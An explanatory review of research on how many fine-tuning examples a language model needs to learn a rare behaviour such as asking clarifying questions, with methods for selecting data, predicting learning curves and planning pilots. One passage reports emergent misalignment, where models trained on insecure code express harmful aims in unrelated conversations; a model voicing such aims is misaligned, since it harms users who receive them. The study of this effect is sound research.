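Wang and colleagues used their theory of prior barriers to design PASS, a method for selecting training examples. It groups examples of the desired responses by how similar their representations are in the pretrained model, then averages the representations of right and wrong responses separately in each group. A candidate training example scores well if its representation is closer to those of the right responses than to those of the nearest kind of wrong response.

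The method then decides which groups need the most examples. The pretrained model answers a set of reference questions, and if its answers lie close to the wrong responses, the group gets a high estimated barrier B. The weight for each group is proportional to

e^B / γ

where γ measures how closely the model's answers already match the right ones. PASS picks examples one at a time, favouring groups with high weights but giving less credit for each additional example of the same kind. It also penalises examples that resemble ones it has already chosen or that support a wrong response.

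Wang and colleagues fine-tuned two 7-billion-parameter models on 5,000 or 10,000 examples chosen from about 300,000. With 5,000 examples, PASS scored 2.2 points higher than random selection for Mistral and 3.1 points higher for Qwen. With 10,000, it scored 1.4 points higher for Mistral and the same for Qwen (65.6). For Mistral with 5,000 examples, adjusting how strongly PASS avoids similar examples changed the score by −0.5 to +0.75 points, so a small lead over another method may not be meaningful.

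These results are weak evidence about a dataset of 50 examples, where there is hardly anything to choose from. The idea may still help a developer decide which examples to write. If the original model already asks about missing years but never about missing currencies, the next examples should cover missing currencies.

### Common behaviours first

The order of training can matter as well as the choice of examples. In *Tuning Language Models for Robust Prediction of Diverse User Behaviors*, Meng, Ding and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to predict what smartphone users would do next. The model only had to name the behaviour, such as shopping or watching a match, which differs from learning to behave in a new way. Of the 37 kinds of behaviour in the data, 16 common ones made up more than 97% of cases.

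Their method, BehaviorLM, has two stages. In the first, the model trains on the common behaviours but not the rare ones, along with some general conversations to preserve its other abilities. In the second, it trains on a small balanced set with the same number of examples for every behaviour. The researchers choose examples that the first-stage model gets wrong, especially those where it confuses one common behaviour with another or one rare behaviour with another.

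BehaviorLM, which is fine-tuned in two stages starting with the common behaviours, predicted rare behaviours correctly 39% of the time, compared with about 29% for models fine-tuned on everything at once. It was also slightly better on the most common behaviours. Fewer than 20 examples of each behaviour were enough in the second stage, and choosing them by difficulty worked better than choosing them at random. When Meng and colleagues trained on all behaviours in the first stage instead, accuracy on rare ones fell by 10.6%. Starting with the less common behaviours also gave worse results.

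The second stage may account for less of the improvement than it appears to. In a preliminary test, a model trained only on the common behaviours predicted the rare ones correctly 39% of the time, although it had never seen a rare behaviour as the right answer. If the two tests are comparable, most of the improvement came from avoiding the unbalanced data.

Many of the rare behaviours closely resembled common ones, as watching a match resembles watching videos. Training on the common behaviour first might therefore suit an assistant that learns to ask about missing years and later about missing currencies. It could make the rare behaviour harder to learn if the common behaviour is answering immediately, because the first stage would then strengthen the response that the rare examples are meant to change.

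### Fine-tuning with examples in the prompt

A language model can often pick up a task from a few solved examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights. Bornschein, Lyle and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation*, combined this with fine-tuning. Each training sequence contains several solved examples followed by a new one, and the loss covers all the answers. When the model is used, its prompt also includes solved examples. The table shows average accuracy for Gemma 2 models on 23 reasoning tasks.

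| Model size | Examples per task | Fine-tuning only | Prompt only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 30 | 27.3% | 37.2% | 55.3% |
| 9 billion | 30 | 52.8% | 57.1% | 68.7% |
| 27 billion | 30 | 62.6% | 64.6% | 72.3% |
| 27 billion | About 150 | 72.6% | 64.2% | 81.8% |

The combined method typically matched the accuracy of the others with between a tenth and a third as many examples. The prompt probably establishes what kind of task it is, which leaves fine-tuning to improve how well the model does it. Each example also appears more often than in ordinary fine-tuning, because it is used in many different combinations.

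The benefit over ordinary fine-tuning may be smaller in practice. These figures come from full fine-tuning. When the researchers used LoRA on the 9-billion-parameter model with 30 examples, fine-tuning alone reached 59.1% and the combined method 67.6%, roughly half the gap seen with full fine-tuning. The main tests also gave the models no added instructions. On one task with reversed labels, an instruction explaining the reversal substantially improved both methods, so a clear written instruction may provide some of the information a model would otherwise learn from examples.

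The method helped little with translation. It was only slightly better than examples in the prompt alone when translating English into Kurdish, and fine-tuning made results slightly worse when translating less common languages into English. The main drawback is that every request needs a longer prompt, but in the researchers' tests a single example in the prompt gave most of the benefit, and using more than about five added little.

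Bornschein and colleagues also found a way to choose the learning rate and number of epochs without setting examples aside. The model predicts the answer to each example before training on it, and the developer keeps the settings that gave the best predictions over the whole run. With 30 examples, the combined method did about equally well when all tasks shared one fixed group of settings, so it needs less tuning than ordinary fine-tuning.

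### The remedies compared

| Remedy | Source | Measured result | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| More epochs on fewer examples | Kopiczko and colleagues | 17% with 1 epoch, 39% with 32, for equal updates | Later training may undo the gain |
| Generated variants | Tyagi and Heimersheim | Doubling the positives was worth about as much as doubling the real ones (probes only) | Too many variants reduce accuracy |
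| Expert labels on hard cases | Krause and Chang | Kappa up by 0.15 to 0.20 in the larger model, no real change in the smaller | Expert time and a large unlabelled collection |
| PASS | Wang and colleagues | 0 to 3.1 points above random selection | Reference examples and a large collection to choose from |
| Common behaviours first | Meng and colleagues | 39% on rare behaviours, compared with about 29% | Two stages of training |
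| Examples in the prompt and fine-tuning | Bornschein and colleagues | 72.3% with 30 examples, compared with 62.6% for fine-tuning alone | A longer prompt for every request |

None of these experiments taught a model to ask clarifying questions, and nobody has compared all the remedies on one behaviour. With 100 examples, more epochs and contrasting pairs are a reasonable place to start because both take little effort. Prompt examples are worth adding if the longer prompts are practical, and experts' time is better used on the requests that the resulting model still gets wrong.

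### What training harder can damage

Longer training can make a model worse at following other instructions. O'Neill and colleagues measured this with IFEval, which tests whether a model follows explicit requirements such as a word limit. The untuned 8-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 0.78. After full fine-tuning on a customer support task, it scored 0.73 at two epochs and 0.34 at eight. Scores fell with more epochs in about half of the combinations of model and task, and using LoRA did not prevent this. Training on one task also lowered scores on the other three, by 0.05 to 0.44.

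Repetition may not be the only cause. A single eight-epoch run with a constant learning rate scored 0.15 on IFEval, compared with 0.39 when the rate fell during training. Kopiczko and colleagues found that many epochs on 200 examples damaged general knowledge less than the same number of updates on fresh examples. But their test compared the probabilities of multiple-choice answers, so a model could pass it and still ignore instructions when writing a reply.

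Most of these experiments would have missed false triggers because they didn't test the model on inputs where the behaviour was unwanted. A mathematics test, for example, can't show whether a model now reasons for thousands of tokens about a simple greeting. A developer who uses copies, weights or many epochs to raise the success rate should measure both rates at the same checkpoints (versions of the model saved during training).

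Fine-tuning can also change behaviour far outside the trained task. In one form of this, called emergent misalignment, some models trained on code with hidden security flaws express harmful aims in unrelated conversations. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) trained 12 open models on such code and compared them with copies trained on secure code. Only two of the 12, each with more than 200 billion parameters, showed the effect with both random seeds.

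The harmful effect usually appeared after the models had learned most of the task. In the seven runs that showed the effect, the models had reached an average of 93% of their final skill at writing insecure code by the last checkpoint where the effect was not statistically significant. Five of the seven had reached at least 90%. A smaller effect could have existed earlier without being statistically significant. The researchers had no access to checkpoints for GPT-4o, but cutting its learning rate to 3% of the usual value removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the task performance.

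Each model saw its training examples only once, over about 40 updates, so a model can be overtrained without seeing any example twice. The examples were harmful in themselves, so there is no reason to expect the same result from a hundred clarifying questions. Still, the order of events suggests a precaution for any behaviour. Schreiber and Goldstein recommend saving checkpoints during training and stopping before the side effects appear. For the clarification assistant, that means using the earliest checkpoint that meets the targets for success and false triggers, even if the model hasn't memorised its examples.

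## How can the number needed be estimated before collecting the data?

A developer can label about 32 examples and measure whether they would move the model's weights in similar directions. This requires no fine-tuning, but the estimate is rough, and nobody has tested the method on a rare behaviour in a mixed dataset. The developer can instead fine-tune on a few small datasets and extrapolate the learning curve to larger ones. This measures the behaviour itself, but fails if all the small datasets are too small for the model to begin learning it. Either estimate can be several times too high or too low, so it is safer to collect the data in rounds.

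### Predicting the learning curve from 32 examples

Je and Raffel developed the first method from their measurements on 30 specialised tasks. They summarise each task's learning curve by the area under it (AUC). The vertical axis is accuracy, rescaled to be 0 before fine-tuning and 1 at the ceiling. The horizontal axis, x, is the logarithm of the number of examples divided by the logarithm of 5,000, so it also runs from 0 to 1. The fewer examples a task needs for most of its improvement, the larger the area.

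The method predicts this area for a new task, then turns it back into a curve:

1. The model answers up to 2,500 unlabelled inputs. Its confidence in each answer is the average probability it gave to the tokens it chose.
2. The developer picks 32 inputs at random from the least confident tenth and labels them.
3. A program calculates the gradient of the loss for each labelled example, using a LoRA adapter to save memory.
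4. The program compares the gradients in all 496 pairs by cosine similarity, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for perpendicular directions and −1 for opposite ones. It takes the median.
5. A linear regression converts the median into an area. For Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, AUC = 0.310 + 0.545 × median similarity.
6. The predicted curve is f(x) = x^p, where p = (1 − AUC)/AUC. This choice of p gives the curve the right area, because the area under x^p from 0 to 1 is 1/(p + 1).

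To reach a fraction y of the attainable gain, the model then needs

n = 5,000^(y^(1/p))

examples. With an area of 0.7, p is 0.43. For 90% of the gain, y^(1/p) is 0.782, and 5,000^0.782 is about 780.

| Area under the curve | Examples for 50% of the gain | Examples for 90% of the gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 560 | 3,400 |
| 0.4 | 210 | 2,800 |
| 0.5 | 70 | 2,100 |
| 0.7 | 5 | 780 |

The average area across the 30 tasks was 0.42, and only one task had an area above 0.7, so the row for 0.4 is the most typical. The figure of 5 examples is extrapolated from the formula, since the smallest dataset in the study had 50.

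The estimate of 780 examples for an area of 0.7 depends on a logarithmic scale, which is easy to miss because the paper's definition of the area averages over every count from 0 to 5,000. An ordinary scale would give about 3,900 examples. The 90% is a share of the attainable gain, which is easy to mistake for a success rate. If an assistant asks for clarification on 5% of ambiguous requests before fine-tuning and could reach 95%, 90% of the gain takes it to 86%.

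### Why conflicting gradients suggest that more data is needed

Suppose training takes one small step to reduce the loss on example i. If g_i and g_j are the gradients for examples i and j, and η is the learning rate, the loss on example j changes by roughly

−η × |g_i| × |g_j| × cos(g_i, g_j)

When the cosine is high, a training step that helps with one example also helps with the other, so a few examples can teach the model most of the task. When it is near zero, each example teaches something separate, as with unrelated facts. When it is negative, learning one example undoes some of what the model learned from the other, so the model needs more data to find a rule that fits both.

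The gradients describe only the first step from the original model. They might be similar across examples because the examples all need the same answer format, even if the harder part of the task varies a lot. Je and Raffel have no full theory of why the measure works, or of why it works better on examples the model is unsure about.

### How accurate the prediction is

Je and Raffel predicted each task's area using a regression fitted to the other 29. The mean error in the area was 0.086, which the paper gives as 8.6%. If the predicted area is 0.4, the estimate for 90% of the gain is 2,800 examples, and an error of that size in either direction gives a range of 2,200 to 3,300. For 50% of the gain, the range is 80 to 490. The estimate for 90% looks more precise partly because the method assumes that every task reaches its ceiling by 5,000 examples.

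The rank correlation between the similarity measure and the true area was 0.675. Other predictors did worse, with mean errors of 0.130 for the size of the gradients, 0.133 for the model's confidence and 0.124 for gradient similarity on randomly chosen examples. A very weak baseline, which assumed no improvement before 5,000 examples, had an error of 0.391. Based on the published areas, always guessing the average of the other 29 tasks would give an error of about 0.13. The three other predictors were therefore hardly better than a constant guess, and the similarity measure reduced the error by about a third.

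Following the prediction still saved work. When the goal was 90% of the ceiling, it led to about 700 unnecessary labels per task and one extra training run. Labelling 5,000 examples at the start led to about 2,600 unnecessary labels, and working up through the dataset sizes took five extra runs.

The method probably does worst on the slowest tasks. A median similarity of zero gives a predicted area of 0.31, but seven of the 30 tasks had smaller areas, so the predictions for those tasks are too optimistic unless the median is negative. Predictions were also poor for two broad knowledge tests on which the model stayed below 75% of human level even with 10,000 examples.

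Anyone using a different model would also have to refit the regression, which first requires full learning curves for a range of tasks. Je and Raffel refitted it for a Mistral and a Qwen model and found a weaker relationship. Most of the 30 tasks involved choosing a category or an answer from a list. On ten further tasks, four of which required the model to write an answer, the mean error was 0.109.

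### Why the method is hard to apply to a rare behaviour

Each of the 30 tasks was its own dataset, whereas examples of a rare behaviour are usually mixed with other data. If 1% of requests are ambiguous, a random pool of 2,500 contains about 25 of them. Even if all 25 were in the least confident tenth of the pool, a random sample of 32 from those 250 requests would include only about three. The gradients would give little information about learning to ask for clarification.

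Using only ambiguous requests creates the opposite problem. Every example would push the model towards starting its reply with a question, so the gradients would probably point in similar directions and the method would predict that few examples are needed. That many examples might teach the model to ask questions, but not to ask them only when a request is ambiguous.

A set of 16 ambiguous and 16 clear requests is closer to the real task. Of its 496 pairs, 256 combine an ambiguous request with a clear one, so if those pairs conflict the most, the median falls among them. With 20 ambiguous requests and 12 clear ones, only 240 pairs are mixed, which is fewer than half, and the median could be much higher. The estimate would then depend on the developer's arbitrary choice of how many requests of each kind to include.

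### Extending the curve from a pilot

In *How Much More Data Do I Need?*, Lucas, Acuna and colleagues (2022) studied the direct method on image models. A developer trains a model on growing subsets of the available data, fits a curve to the scores and calculates how many examples would reach the target score. After collecting those examples, the developer trains again and refits the curve with the new score.

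Small errors in predicted accuracy lead to large errors in the estimated amount of data needed. One image classifier needed 900,000 images to reach 67% accuracy. Curves fitted to results from up to 600,000 images predicted its accuracy with errors of 1 to 6 percentage points, but their estimates of the number of images needed were off by 120,000 to 310,000.

The same thing can happen on a much smaller scale. Suppose the clarification assistant fails to ask on 48% of ambiguous requests after training on 50 clarifying questions, 34% after 100 and 24% after 200. The table shows three power laws that match the first and last results exactly and differ only in the floor.

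| Assumed floor | Fitted failure rate with 100 examples | Predicted failure rate with 400 | Examples needed for a 10% failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 33.9% | 17.0% | 1,150 |
| 4% | 33.7% | 17.5% | 1,660 |
| 8% | 33.3% | 18.1% | 4,650 |

No realistic test could tell these curves apart at 100 examples. Their predictions for 400 are also close, but their final estimates differ by a factor of four. The pilot is therefore good enough to predict the effect of the next doubling, but not to decide how many examples to collect in total.

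Lucas and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by simulating data collection for seven image tasks, drawn from six datasets. With one round of collection, three of the four kinds of curve they tried underestimated the data needed on all but one task. With up to five rounds, every kind led to collecting at least 90% of the data needed on all but one task. Aiming slightly above the target, by a margin chosen on an earlier task, corrected most of the remaining shortfall. With this correction, five rounds led to collecting between 1.03 and 2.5 times the minimum amount of data, while a single round sometimes led to more than 20 times the minimum.

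When there is time for only one more round of data collection, the lowest and highest estimates from several kinds of curve give a rough range. In image classification, this range contained the true requirement more than 80% of the time. In 3D object detection, it could run from about half the true requirement to 31 times as much, which is too wide to be very useful.

Extrapolation can work well on text when the pilot is large and the curve is smooth. Chang, Rashid and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Sample Size Determination in Natural Language Understanding*, trained a small transformer on 1% to 10% of four text-classification datasets. Curves fitted to the results predicted accuracy after training on most or all of the data to within about 0.9 percentage points. But 10% of each dataset was roughly 1,700 to 39,000 examples, more than most developers would collect for one behaviour. Giving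 more weight to results from the larger pilot datasets improved predictions for two of the three kinds of curve they tested this way, probably because those results are less noisy.

Poorly chosen training settings can also distort the curve. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) pretrained small language models with up to 256 combinations of settings, such as the learning rate, at each size. They couldn't see the trend with 4 or 16 combinations, but it was clear with 64. Fine-tuning starts from a trained model, so it may be less sensitive to these settings, but a pilot should at least try several learning rates at its smallest and largest sizes.

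### When the whole pilot is below the threshold

A curve can't predict a sudden improvement that begins beyond the data it was fitted to. Lin and colleagues found a mild form of this problem with fine-tuning loss, which falls slowly at first and later follows a power law. *LENSLLM* (2025) describes the same two phases.

To extrapolate only from the later phase, Lin and colleagues start with the largest pilot dataset and repeatedly halve it. They fit a straight line to the logarithms of loss and dataset size, and stop when a new result lies more than five standard deviations from the line. This worked better than fitting their full formula to all the results. But they acknowledge that it becomes less accurate when every pilot result comes from the slow early phase, because there are then no later-phase results to extrapolate from.

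Success rates in a small pilot may give no sign that more examples would work. The tool-use behaviour that Pallakonda and colleagues studied never appeared with fewer than 750 examples, so a pilot with 50, 100, 200 and 400 examples would have failed at all four sizes, and no curve fitted to those results could have predicted success at 1,000.

Irregular curves are fairly common in other kinds of machine learning. *LCDB 1.1* (Yan, Mohr and Viering, 2025) found that about 14% of learning curves for tabular data either got worse at some point or improved faster after a slow start, and that standard formulas fitted these curves less well. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 language tasks and found that only 18 showed predictable improvement as pretraining loss fell. Neither figure measures how often fine-tuning has a threshold, but both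 are reasons not to assume a smooth curve.

A more sensitive measurement, such as the probability of the behaviour's first token, may show progress before the behaviour appears. Suppose an assistant gives the first token of a clarifying question a probability of 0.3% before fine-tuning, 1% with 50 examples, 3% with 100 and 10% with 200. The assistant might still never ask, but the log odds at 50, 100 and 200 examples are −4.6, −3.5 and −2.2, a rise of about 1.2 each time the number of examples doubles. If that continues, the probability will pass 50% at around 800 examples.

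This is still an extrapolation, and the trend may not continue. If the probability doesn't rise at all in the pilot, the developer can say only that the number needed is greater than the largest number tested, at least with those examples and settings.

### A plan for the clarifying-question assistant

A developer using Llama 3.1 8B Instruct might want a success rate of at least 90% and a false-trigger rate of at most 0.1%. They could begin with 16 ambiguous and 16 clear requests. If the median gradient similarity were 0.2, the predicted area would be 0.42, so about 2,700 examples would be needed for 90% of the gain. Half of them, about 1,350, would be clarifying questions. For the reasons above, this is only a rough estimate of the number needed.

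The pilot needs 200 clarifying questions that cover several kinds of missing information. The developer trains with 50, 100 and 200 of them, using five seeds at each size. At the two smaller sizes, the questions are sampled separately for each seed so the results don't depend on one lucky sample. Every run also uses the same 9,900 other examples, including clear versions of the ambiguous requests. With three epochs and batches of 32, each run has between 933 and 947 updates, so differences in training length can't explain the results.

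Testing takes more ambiguous requests than the pilot training does:

- **For comparing runs:** 200 ambiguous requests and 1,000 clear ones. This measures the success rate to within about seven percentage points, but detects only large problems with false triggers.
- **For the final check:** another 300 ambiguous requests and 3,000 clear ones, which the developer uses only once. If the model asks on at least 281 of the 300, the 95% Wilson interval lies above 90%. If it asks on none of the 3,000, its false-trigger rate is probably below 0.1%.

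Both sets should include a kind of missing information that never appears in training, such as an unspecified currency, with its results kept separate.

If the pilot doesn't meet the target, the developer doubles the number of clarifying questions to 400, then 800 and 1,600, and does five runs at each size. Collection stops when all five runs reach 90% on the first test set with no more than one false trigger. The developer then runs the final check on the chosen model. If the developer plans to retrain often, five successful runs aren't enough, because the true failure rate could still be high.

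Collection should also stop if doubling the data twice in a row removes less than a tenth of the remaining failures each time. Even at a tenth per doubling, halving the failures would take nearly 100 times as much data, so it would be better to examine the failures and change the examples.

The table shows what the first results might mean.

| Result with 50, 100 and 200 examples | Likely meaning | Next step |
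|---|---|---|
| Most runs meet the target by 200 | The original model already had most of the behaviour | Run more seeds, then the final check |
| Success rises steadily in every run | The model is learning but is not yet reliable | Double the data and refit the curve |
| Some runs succeed and others score near zero | The count is close to the threshold | Train for longer, then double the data |
| Success stays near zero, but the probability of a question rises | The pilot is below the threshold | Train for longer or double the data |
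| Neither the success rate nor the probability rises | The settings, the examples or the model's knowledge may be at fault | Test on the training requests before collecting more |
| Success and false triggers both rise | The model is learning to ask too often | Add clear requests that resemble the ambiguous ones |
| Success rises only on the kinds of request in the training data | The model has learned the behaviour narrowly | Add new kinds of missing information |

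Estimates from the second row are the most trustworthy, because the fitted curve extends only a little beyond the data. In the third row, the developer should count successful runs at each size instead of fitting a curve to the average.

Later rounds cost more to train, but a developer may be able to abandon poor runs early. *TuneAhead* (Luo, Long and colleagues, 2026) predicts a run's final score from properties of the dataset and the first 100 updates. On 370 test runs, 95% of predictions were within three percentage points of the true score on a general knowledge test. The method learns from hundreds of earlier runs and needs the dataset to exist already, so it can help a developer decide whether to finish a run, but not how many clarifying questions to write.
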